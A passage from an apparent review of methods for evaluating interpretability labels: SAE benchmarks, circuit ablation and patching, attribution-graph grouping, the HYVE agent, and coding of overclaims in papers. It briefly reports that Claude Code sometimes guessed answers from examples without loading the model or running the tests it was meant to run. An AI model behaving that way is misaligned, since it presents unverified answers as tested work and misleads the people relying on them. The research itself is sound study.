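Neuronpedia keeps the scorer's verdicts but not which tokens it had marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks behind all of these fuzzing results. The software's fixed random seed offered a way to do this, but Neuronpedia's 2025 installation had not recorded which version of the code produced the runs.

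To rerun the stored runs, Chen installed the version of the software that Neuronpedia's current setup specifies and replaced the call to the language model with a stub that only recorded the prompt. The marks matched Chen's own reimplementation on all 50,699 items, but this only compared two pieces of code, so Chen also checked the order of the items against the stored data. The software shuffles the items using the random state left by the marking step, so their order depends indirectly on the seed and the number of marks. The rebuilt order matched the stored order for every run. With the number of marks off by one, it would have matched for only 18 per cent of runs.

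The order provides no evidence that the threshold was 0.3 when the runs took place, because marking active snippets involves no random numbers. In 112 of 1,001 runs, the accuracy Neuronpedia displays also differs from the accuracy calculated from the stored verdicts.

Storing the marked positions would have taken a few numbers per item and made the exercise unnecessary. The seed and the code version help only as long as someone can still run the old software, so they can't replace the stored positions.

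### Tests with known answers

Controls show whether a score depends on the right things, but not whether a particular label is correct. To check a label, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Chen cites two benchmarks of this general kind. FIND (Schwettmann and colleagues, 2023) tests descriptions of functions whose behaviour the researchers already know. CoSy (Kopf and colleagues, 2024) checks a neuron's label against images generated to show the concept. CoSy provides a weaker check because the researchers know what the images should contain but not what the neuron responds to.

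Artificial data can also test whether there was a correct feature to label. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of features. When some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, found 43 per cent of the true directions.

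When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them and BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are right. These figures probably don't apply to language models, where nobody knows how many directions there are and concepts tend to occur together. TopK's advantage also did not extend to Gemma, where its frozen versions still came close to the fully trained one.

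In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin used artificial data to audit the tests used to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A good test should rank SAEs in order of their true quality, give similar results when rerun on the same SAE, and show improvement as an SAE trains. Two tests in SAEBench failed several of these criteria, and Chanin advises against using them. Both measure the effects of removing features rather than the quality of labels.

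On real data, human annotations can serve as the answer key. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features from image models to concepts that people had already marked, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They treat a feature as present in an image if its activation is above zero and compare this with the annotations using the F₁ score:

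F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's images that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's images that activate the feature.

Several features may share one concept, so the method builds a group. It picks the feature that best matches the concept, sets aside the images that feature already covers, and repeats this on the remaining images until F₁ stops improving. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. One feature fires on 50 of them and nothing else, which gives an F₁ of 0.67. A second fires on 40 of the other 50 and on 10 images without stripes. Together they have a precision and recall of 0.9, so F₁ is also 0.9.

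A large SAE has more features, so it will produce better matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a random control into their measure by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A feature can still match a concept for the wrong reason, for example because striped birds tend to appear against the same background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in only one respect, such as a plain or a striped belly. Features matched to stripes should switch on when stripes appear and off when they disappear. They report that only the matching score and this paired-image test, among the measures they tried, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger SAEs matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on the paired images, so better matches did not always mean the features responded to the concept itself.

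Like Network Dissection, this method uses a fixed list of concepts, not free-text labels. A labelling study could still use it to build an answer key from features that match a concept closely and pass the paired-image test. The meaning of these features is fairly well established, so researchers could check whether an explainer that sees only the usual examples identifies the same concept.

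## Labelling circuits and testing labels by intervention

A label can pass all of these controls and still describe only when a component is active. To find out what the component does, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that high-scoring GPT-4 labels lacked causal support. Such tests matter most for circuits, which are groups of components that together produce an output. A label in a circuit describes a step in a computation, so it can be wrong even if it perfectly predicts when the component fires.

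### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. Patching replaces the output with what the same component produced on another prompt. Steering makes the output stronger or weaker.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses ablation and patching to study how Llama-3-8B, a Meta model, solves sums of the form "A + B + C =". The team tested attention heads and MLPs (blocks of neurons) on 99 sums that the model gets right. At the last token, one head in layer 16 gives 98 per cent of its attention to the first number. Ablating this head cut accuracy from 100 to 19 per cent, so the model needs it. The team then replaced the head's output with its output from a sum with a different first number. The model gave the answer that fits the different number in 98 per cent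 of cases, which is strong evidence that the head carries the first number to the end of the prompt.

| Component | Evidence without intervention | Accuracy after ablation | Answers changed by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Attends to the first number | 19% | 98% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Attends to the third number | 75% | 2% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | Attends mostly to the third number | 98% | Not given |
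| Layer 20 MLP | Output seldom points to the answer | 74% | 24–27% |
| Layer 31 MLP | Output often points to the answer | 99% | 0% |

To see whether a component "points to" the answer, the team read its output as if it were the model's final prediction. The right answer was among the top five predictions for the layer 31 MLP on 57 per cent of the sums, but for the layer 20 MLP on only 5 per cent. An annotator relying on this evidence would probably label the layer 31 MLP "produces the answer", but the model does almost as well without that MLP and much worse without the layer 20 MLP.

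Ablation can mislead too, because a head's label may be right even if ablating the head changes nothing. Ablating head 31 in layer 15 alone leaves accuracy at 98 per cent, but ablating it when head 3 is already off cuts accuracy from 75 to 41 per cent. Ablating a third head as well cuts accuracy to 12 per cent, although ablating that head alone makes no difference. The extra heads are backups for carrying the third number.

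Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring is also based on steering, and it gives higher scores to labels that describe a feature's effect. But the effect has to be visible in the text that the altered model writes. Altering a head that carries the third number of a sum changes the answer without introducing any topic that a label could match.

### Labels written from effects

A pipeline can also use a feature's effects to write its label. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) credit Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) with adding this kind of evidence to automatic labelling. One method that takes little compute is to multiply the direction that a feature adds to the model's activations by the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The feature directly promotes the tokens that score highest. Liu and colleagues' agent, which labels both what activates a feature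 and what the feature affects, measures the effect by intervention instead.

*Circuit Insights* introduces two methods, WeightLens and CircuitLens. Both use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. This makes it easy to calculate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (**d**_earlier · **e**_later)

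Here **d** is the direction that a feature writes to and **e** is the direction that it reads from. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. WeightLens uses it to label features without any text corpus:

1. Find the tokens whose own representations best match the direction the feature reads from, and the tokens that the feature promotes most. Keep only extreme values, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
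2. Find the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add their tokens to the list of possible inputs.
3. Run each possible input token through the model and discard those that do not activate the feature.

The method needs no explainer either. Standard software merges different forms of the same word, and the remaining tokens are the label. The labels therefore cannot depend on the choice of examples and explainer, which strongly affected scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, and a rerun on the same weights should reproduce the labels exactly. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that WeightLens matches or beats existing methods on features that respond to particular tokens in any context. It does not produce stable labels for features that depend on context. The check in step 3 covers only the inputs, and the team has no equivalent check for the promoted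 tokens.

CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. It samples 100 texts from the whole range of activations, giving each text a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of texts in its band of activation strength. A band with 10,000 texts has only about twice the total weight of a band with ten. For each text, CircuitLens calculates which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads, and hides the rest from the explainer. It can also mark the output tokens that the feature influenced. It groups texts with similar contributors, and the explainer describes each group before combining the descriptions.

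This should help with a feature that fires when a text refers back to something already mentioned, because the token where it fires does not show what the earlier mention was. But the contributions are still estimates, because the calculation treats attention patterns as fixed and removing a token could change them.

### Three ways to group components

An attribution graph applies the same kind of calculation to a single prompt. It shows which components influenced the output and how strongly they influenced one another. The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which earlier studies found that models first arrive at Texas and then at Austin. Even for short factual prompts, a graph for Gemma-2-2B usually contains 600 to 5,000 features. Researchers make it readable by grouping features with similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say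 Austin". This takes one to two hours per graph.

The simplest way to automate this is to have a language model sort the features by their labels. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use GPT-5 mini for every step. It first labels each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses. It then reads the labels of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups, and leaves out features that seem irrelevant. Next, it sorts the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly into existing groups. Finally, it merges equivalent groups and moves misplaced features. The instructions require GPT-5 mini to separate features that represent a concept from features that make the model output it. The method does not use a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its links to other features.

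Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do across a set of similar prompts:

1. Trace the neurons that contribute most to the model's five likeliest next tokens.
2. Give each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. One part records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each possible output.
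3. Compare every pair of neurons on both parts, and sort similar neurons into a number of groups that a researcher chooses (64 for the capitals prompts).
4. Generate several descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, keep the ones with the best simulation scores, and have Claude Opus 4.6 condense them into a short name.

In step 3, the similarity on a prompt is

s = 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the similarity of the inputs, c is the similarity of the outputs, and negative values count as zero. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, s is only 0.18, while a simple average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a score of zero, so they are unlikely to end up in the same group.

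*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) instead tests each feature on new prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". In an earlier version of the method, a person vetted the concepts. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. For example, a feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the prompts counts as a detector for that word. Another feature peaks on "is" in the original Dallas prompt. On the new prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", just before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)". From the Dallas prompt alone, it could have been taken for a detector of the word "is". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

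| | Patel and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Birardi and Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for grouping | Label texts | Contributions from inputs and to outputs | Activity on new prompts |
| What does the grouping | GPT-5 mini | Clustering algorithm | Fixed rules |
| Main choices made by people | Instructions | Number of groups | Thresholds and roles |
| What to save for a rerun | All prompts and replies | Profiles, settings and descriptions | Concepts, new prompts and activations |

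The rules in Birardi and Paulo's method are the easiest part to rerun, because anyone with the saved activations can apply them. The rules are also fairly insensitive to the exact thresholds, since moving a threshold by 10 per cent changed the role of at most 1.5 per cent of features. The choice of four roles is more arbitrary, because several clustering methods found between 8 and 13 natural groups in the same data.

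A group's name can change even if the group does not. The appendix to *ADAG* lists the capitals groups twice. Group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one list and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other ("not" means the group suppresses these outputs). Group 0 is named both "western state capitals" and "Montana capitals". The two lists probably come from separate runs of the step that condenses the descriptions. Someone who saw only the second list might think group 8 concerns one state.

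### Whether an automatic score is a fair judge

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In the feature test, a language model reads a description of a group and picks which one of ten features belongs to it. In the text test, it picks which five of ten texts activate features in the group.

| Groups | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
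| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 11.6 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. The text test supports this, but the feature test is biased towards the automatic groups. It measures whether the features in a group have similar labels, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups by putting features with similar labels together. A person might group two features because of their place in the graph, even if their labels look unrelated.

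The wrong answers in the feature test may also be easier to rule out for the automatic groups. They come from ungrouped features. People grouped only about 34 of roughly 585 features per graph, so many of the rest would probably have fitted a group. If a person put four Texas features in a group and ignored a fifth, the fifth could appear as a "wrong" answer. This would explain why the automatic score stays close to 82 per cent for the top 50 to 200 features but rises to 93 per cent when GPT-5 mini can group every feature.

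Changing the judge does not remove these problems, because the test items stay the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, the automatic groups still did much better on the feature test, while the human groups were about one point ahead on the text test. A one-point difference means little with 15 graphs, three of which are about Michael Jordan playing basketball. Neither test measures the quality of the names people gave their groups, because a language model wrote new descriptions for all the groups.

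A group can also be coherent and score well while explaining very little about how the model computes its answer. Earlier work found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the result. On about 200 addition prompts, Patel and colleagues' method produced 1,885 groups, and a language model judged that only 12 of their names described a step in the arithmetic. Most of the names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored an average of 87 per cent on the feature test and 70 per cent on the text test.

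In *ADAG*, a human expert and a language model described the same eight hand-made groups, and a simulator scored their descriptions. The average scores for inputs were almost equal (0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the model), but the model did much better on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the model's score is for the best of 20 descriptions, as chosen by the same simulator, while the expert apparently wrote one. If the scores of individual descriptions had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 would be about 0.19 above average, which is more than the 0.16 gap on outputs. The team could make the comparison fair by choosing the best description on some prompts and scoring it on others.

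Comparing groups by how much of a graph they cover can also be unfair when one method groups many more features than the other. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's method grouped 458 features, which carry 53 per cent of the influence from the input to the output, while the human annotator grouped 21, which carry 30 per cent.

### What interventions add

Patel and colleagues also ran their method on 100 prompts about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a group for the right state or country in 97 prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. In the third, the graph contained no suitable features.

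GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and was surely trained on text saying that Dallas is in Texas, so it could have named a group "Texas" on weak evidence, although the instructions told it to take names from the feature labels. Steering helps to rule this out. Switching the groups off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, including on prompts that the model under study had got wrong. The doubling result is more convincing because almost any large disturbance can make a correct answer less likely.

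Birardi and Paulo measured how often this happens. They tried to make the model give the answer for one item when asked about another, for example the capital of Minnesota instead of Indiana. They suppressed the features labelled for the original item and amplified those labelled for the new one. As a control, they did the same with random features, matched in number and layer. With the default settings, the results were:

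| Topic | Old answer gone, labelled | Old answer gone, random | New answer given, labelled | New answer given, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 93% | 83% | 31% | 5% |
| Book authors | 64% | 88% | 7% | 0% |
| Company founders | 64% | 87% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 38% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

On three of the four topics, random features removed the old answer more often than labelled ones did. Showing only that an answer disappears is therefore weak evidence for a label. An intervention is much less likely to produce a particular new answer by accident.

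The headline success rates are higher, at 73 per cent for capitals and 78 per cent for authors. For these, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair of items, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and counted the best result. Someone who had to choose the settings in advance would succeed less often. For the random control, they tried three sets of features with a similar search for the best strength, and the success rate never exceeded 8 per cent.

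They also compared their groups with human ones, using Dallas as the new item and the other 49 states as the original ones. The automatic groups produced "Austin" for 40 states and the human groups for 38, effectively a tie. The team had only one human-annotated graph to test, so the result may not hold for other prompts. The human groups needed far fewer features, an average of four amplified per attempt compared with 97 for the automatic groups. When the team shuffled the labels among the human annotator's features, the success rate fell to zero, even with all seven combinations. This is good evidence that the labels matter, since the features were the same.

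Steering can also show that a label is misleading. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of its answers. They sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups and steered each one:

| Name of group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
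| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Arora and colleagues highlight the first two groups, whose effects are large and consistent. "Pills safety redirect" has the effect its name suggests. The last two names fit less well. "Medication safety deflection" sounds protective, but switching that group off eliminated harmful answers, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. With 50 answers per setting, changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The names may still describe the text that activates these neurons, but anyone who used them to choose which neurons to suppress would get the opposite of what they wanted.

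### Agents that design their own tests

If interventions are the better test, someone has to design one for each label. HYVE, the agent from the arithmetic example, tries to automate this. For each component in a known circuit, it records observations, proposes a role, plans an intervention to test the proposal, and writes and runs the code. If the result contradicts the proposal, it tries again, up to three times.

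The team tested HYVE on 84 small artificial models with 163 labelled components. The role of each component is known because the models come from short programs for tasks such as calculating what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". HYVE had to choose one of five role categories for each component, describe the role in words, and work out what task the model performed. Two language models graded the descriptions and task answers, and the lower grade counted.

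| Model running HYVE | Right category | Quality of descriptions | Right task | Code ran without error | Test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The category scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the categories apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads. Always picking the most common category for each type of component would be right 64 per cent of the time without examining the model. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best average score on them was only 0.59 out of 1.

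The scores for test plans come from two graduate students, who separately rated HYVE's work on 17 components without knowing which model had produced it. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for the descriptions and 0.96 for the tasks, but only 0.37 for whether a plan was sound. On a larger set covering just GPT-5.4 and Claude, it was 0.46. The students could compare HYVE's descriptions and tasks with correct answers, but they had to decide for themselves whether an experiment would test everything in a proposal. GPT-5.4's lead is fairly large, but the gap between Gemini and Claude may not mean much with so few components and so much disagreement.

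The unsound plans tended to test whether a component mattered instead of what it did. For a model that flags spam words, HYVE proposed that an MLP combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the MLP at the spam words, switch off one neuron and look for a drop in performance. Performance could drop whether or not the MLP used earlier tokens. In the model that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, HYVE planned to ablate a head and check whether the output changed with the true fraction. This could not distinguish a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens from one that prefers "x". The head attends equally, but one of HYVE's descriptions claimed that it prefers "x".

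An agent can give a correct answer without testing it. The team also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HYVE did with the same language model, but intervened in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the model. Similarly, removing the testing stage from HYVE lowered description quality by at most 0.07. Readers therefore need the plan, code and result of each test, including failed ones, to judge whether an agent's label has causal support.

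Three people rated HYVE's descriptions of ten components of the arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini got one right, often because it treated any component whose output points to the answer as helping to produce it. Testing led Claude to correct its description of one of the backup heads. It first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, but ablating the head made no difference. It then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated the two stronger heads as well, and accuracy fell further.

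## Coding the claims made in published interpretability papers

A paper can overstate a label even when an experiment supports it. "Ablating this head changes the answer" and "this head computes the answer" may describe the same experiment, but the second is a much stronger claim. Claim coding measures how often this happens. Annotators classify sentences in papers by the strength of the claim and the strength of the evidence for it. They can disagree about sentences as easily as about features.

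### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues, whose position paper appears in the programme of ICML, a machine learning conference, grade both claims and evidence on a scale devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An earlier paper, *What's your Use Case?*, also used it to sort interpretability claims. Pearl's causal ladder has three rungs:

1. *Association*: two things occur together. Suppose a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, predicts from layer 12 whether a text is positive or negative, and is right 92 per cent of the time. Information about sentiment is then present in layer 12, but the model may not use it.
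2. *Intervention*: changing one thing changes another. Suppose a model has to complete "Mary gave a pencil to", and a researcher patches one attention head with its output from a prompt where the names are swapped. If the model now tends to give the other name, the head affects the choice under the conditions tested. Other heads may affect it too.
3. *Counterfactual*: one particular case would have turned out differently. A model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have written "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in"?

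Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. But the second and third rungs are hard to tell apart for neural networks, because patching changes the activations on a particular prompt, and counterfactuals are also about particular cases. In Pearl's account, computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the hidden factors that led to the observed outcome, make the change, and predict the new outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step.

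That argument seems too strong for claims about activations. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, meaning that they fully explain how an input becomes an output. Rerunning a prompt with the same weights and random seed, and changing only layer 5, shows exactly how that change affects the output for that prompt. The argument is more convincing for claims about concepts such as "location", because nobody has a full list of the concepts a model uses or knows which of them should stay fixed when one changes.

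### How the pilot coded 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues tried out the ladder on 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. They chose papers to cover the main methods in the field, not at random. Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper in an interactive session, copied out its empirical claims word for word and gave each claim two rungs. The method rung is the highest rung that the paper's procedure can reach, and the claim rung depends on the wording. A codebook lists examples of both:

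| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Linear probes, lists of texts that activate a feature, attention maps | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of whether a component is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is the only one | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

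The gap score is

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

For example, suppose a linear probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the paper reports that "the model encodes number in this layer". A linear probe is a rung 1 method and "encodes" is rung 3 wording, so the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. The gap is also 2 when a paper uses a detection score to support "this feature represents Arabic script", because the score shows only that the label predicts the feature's activity.

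Small changes to the paper can change the score:

- "Number is decodable from this layer" is rung 1 wording, so the gap is 0.
- "The model may encode number" still has a gap of 2. The codebook tells annotators to ignore hedges when they choose the rung and to lower their confidence rating, from 1 to 5, instead.
- If the researchers also patch the activations and use the result to support the claim, the method rung is 2 and the gap is 1.
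- If they patch the activations but write only that the layer "is associated with" number, the difference is −1, which counts as 0. Cautious claims therefore can't offset bold ones in the average.

Claude also had worked examples from five calibration papers, with written reasons for each rung. Joshi and colleagues name the two papers whose wording fits their methods well, but do not name the three with stronger wording. One of the named papers evaluates SAEs and describes what the method achieves ("SAEs struggle to reach baseline") instead of what the model does internally.

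Seven models then classified the same 186 claims separately. One was Claude Opus 4.5 again, this time with a fixed prompt. All seven received the same codebook, worked examples and paper texts.

### How far the models agreed

In the interactive session, 99 of 185 claims (53.5 per cent) had a gap, excluding one claim that had no empirical method. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from a cluster bootstrap over papers, is about 44 to 63 per cent. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so limited space in abstracts is probably not the main reason for the strong wording.

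In the breakdown of Claude's confidence ratings, 36 of the 186 claims rested on rung 1 methods and the other 150 on rung 2 methods. No method reached rung 3, so every claim with rung 3 wording automatically had a gap. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which words the codebook assigns to rung 3.

The models agreed less about wording than about methods:

| What the models classified | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% confidence interval | Claims on which all seven agreed |
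|---|---|---|---|
| Method rung | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.77 | 70% |
| Claim rung | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 34% |
| Confidence | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 6% |

Before seeing the data, Joshi and colleagues set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement on both rungs. Only the method rung met it, and its score of 0.66 is still just below Krippendorff's own minimum of 0.667.

Claude's average confidence in the interactive session fell from 4.9 for claims without a gap to 4.0 for claims with a two-rung gap. This is weak evidence that large gaps are harder to judge. The other models were unsure about different claims (the alpha for confidence was 0.11), so the pattern may be specific to Claude.

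### How the headline depends on the annotator

The share of claims with a gap varied widely between models, although they all classified the same claims:

| Annotator | Claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, interactive session | 53.5% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed prompt | 41.9% |
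| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |

The published confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling papers. Of the seven models' estimates, two fall below the interval and two above, one of them only just. The estimates average 51 per cent, so Joshi and colleagues' "roughly half" is a fair summary of the group. But a team using only DeepSeek V3 would have reported about a third, and a team using only Mistral Large about two thirds.

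Most of the variation comes from how the models read the wording. Their average method rungs range only from 1.62 to 1.78, while their average claim rungs range from 2.12 to 2.56. The two Claude models agreed most closely on claim rungs, with a weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. This fits earlier evidence that models from one company tend to share errors, although Gemini and Mistral also agreed well (0.68).

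Claude Opus 4.5 did not reproduce its own result either. It found gaps in 99 claims in the interactive session and in about 78 with the fixed prompt, so its verdict must have changed on at least 21 claims. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the repeated refinement, search tools and human oversight in the interactive session. That is plausible, but all three changed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered. They treat the interactive results as the reference, so the study's main result comes from the part that is hardest to repeat.

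Comparisons between groups of papers may be more reliable than the overall rate. In the interactive session, the average gap rate was 64 per cent for circuit discovery papers and 35 per cent for applied papers. If every model's annotations give the same ranking of these groups, the comparison does not depend much on how strict the annotator is. Anyone with the annotations and the type of each paper could check this.

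### What a gap does and does not mean

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They say it measures "surface-level interpretive risk", meaning what a reader who skims an abstract might wrongly conclude. Researchers often write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap came only from conventions like these, the rate fell from 53.5 to 47.0 per cent.

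One of the anonymous calibration papers shows why the warning is reasonable. It describes an algorithm inside a model as "fully" reverse-engineered, which goes beyond its evidence, but several other groups have replicated its findings. Under the codebook, a paper whose abstract says "the circuit" also gets no credit for explaining later that other circuits may exist.

Their terms are not always so careful. In a table of the models' results, they label the share of claims with a gap the "overclaim rate", and a reader who saw only that table could easily draw the conclusion they warn against.

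The pilot collected data that could show whether strong wording goes with weak findings. Claude recorded whether later work had replicated each result, using citations, code repositories, forum posts and the original researchers' retrospectives. The analysis script contains a test of whether papers with larger gaps replicate less often, but the test is switched off and the appendix gives no result.

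### What another team could rerun

The classification by the seven models is well documented. Joshi and colleagues describe a set of files that includes:

- the codebook and the reasons behind the calibration examples
- a script that stores each paper's text with a checksum, a short code that changes if the text changes
- the exact version of each model and the settings used
- scripts that run the annotation, check that each file follows the required format, and calculate agreement
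- the annotations from all seven models, and from an eighth that ran out of its token budget after 166 claims
- a log of the claims that the team checked against the original papers

The 1,468 calls to the models cost about $139, so money is unlikely to stop anyone from repeating them.

Checking the verdicts is harder. Joshi and colleagues have not published the list of papers, to give the papers' authors time to review the annotations, and the public annotations omit identifying details. Other researchers can therefore recalculate alpha but can't easily look up a claim in its context. The file description also lists 57 annotated papers plus 7 excluded ones, while the study reports 50. Perhaps the 57 include the 7, but a format check would not settle this.

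Claude selected the 186 claims, 135 of them from abstracts, and the seven models in the rerun received that selection. Another annotator might have picked different sentences from the same papers or split one sentence into two claims, and the agreement figures do not include this variation. To measure it, a second model or person would have to extract claims from the full papers without seeing Claude's list.

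### Where the pilot needs more human judgement

People defined the rungs, reviewed the calibration examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the 12 papers they came from. 84 per cent of the claims needed no correction. Most of the errors were about where a claim appeared in the paper, and two were about the method. The check suggests that the basic facts in the dataset are reliable, but it provides little evidence about the claim rungs, on which the models disagreed most.

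A comparison with human coding would help more. The appendix's methods section says that human adjudication of about 25 claims from the calibration papers "provides LLM-human agreement" and refers readers to a later section for the full agreement results, but that section reports only agreement between models.

Even if Joshi and colleagues published the missing figure, it would be weak evidence. The models had the calibration papers as worked examples, so high agreement would partly reflect their ability to copy answers. A better test would have two people apply the codebook to claims that do not appear in any example, without seeing the models' answers. This would measure how well people agree both with each other and with the models.

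Without such a test, the models' agreement could reflect shared errors. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that all the models trained on text that includes interpretability papers, and call their agreement a consistency check instead of proof of validity. The models also share a codebook that assigns words to rungs. A useful control would be a short program that classifies each claim only by looking up its verb in the codebook. If the program matched the models' answers about as well as the models matched each other's, their agreement would show little more than that they can apply a word list.

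The word list itself is inconsistent. Joshi and colleagues also offer a checklist for researchers who are writing papers, which asks them to:

1. state exactly what they measured
2. choose the rung of their method
3. choose the rung of their claim
4. revise the claim or strengthen the method if the claim is on a higher rung
5. list alternatives they have not ruled out
6. say what they varied to test robustness
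7. say which models and tasks the claim covers

The third item of the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as its example of an association. A researcher who used a probe and followed the checklist would tick "association" for both method and claim, and could write "encodes" without breaking its rules. An annotator using the codebook would give the same sentence a gap of 2. If all 23 two-rung gaps were of this kind, adopting the checklist's reading would lower the headline figure from 53.5 to 41.1 per cent. It could fall further, because "encodes" also appears in claims based on patching.

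The codebook and the checklist also classify methods differently. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating "interchange intervention" as another name for patching. The codebook puts both on rung 2, but the checklist puts patching on rung 2 and interchange interventions on rung 3. The codebook is probably right by the pilot's own standards, because Joshi and colleagues argue in another appendix that interchange interventions do not meet the requirements for a counterfactual.

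The word "counterfactual" is also an unreliable guide. Mueller, one of Joshi's co-authors, uses it for any activation a component would not naturally have on the given input, including one set to zero. An annotator who relied on the word would therefore put a simple ablation on rung 3. More capable models might apply the codebook more consistently, but that wouldn't settle which of two conflicting definitions is correct.

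### An audit by human coders

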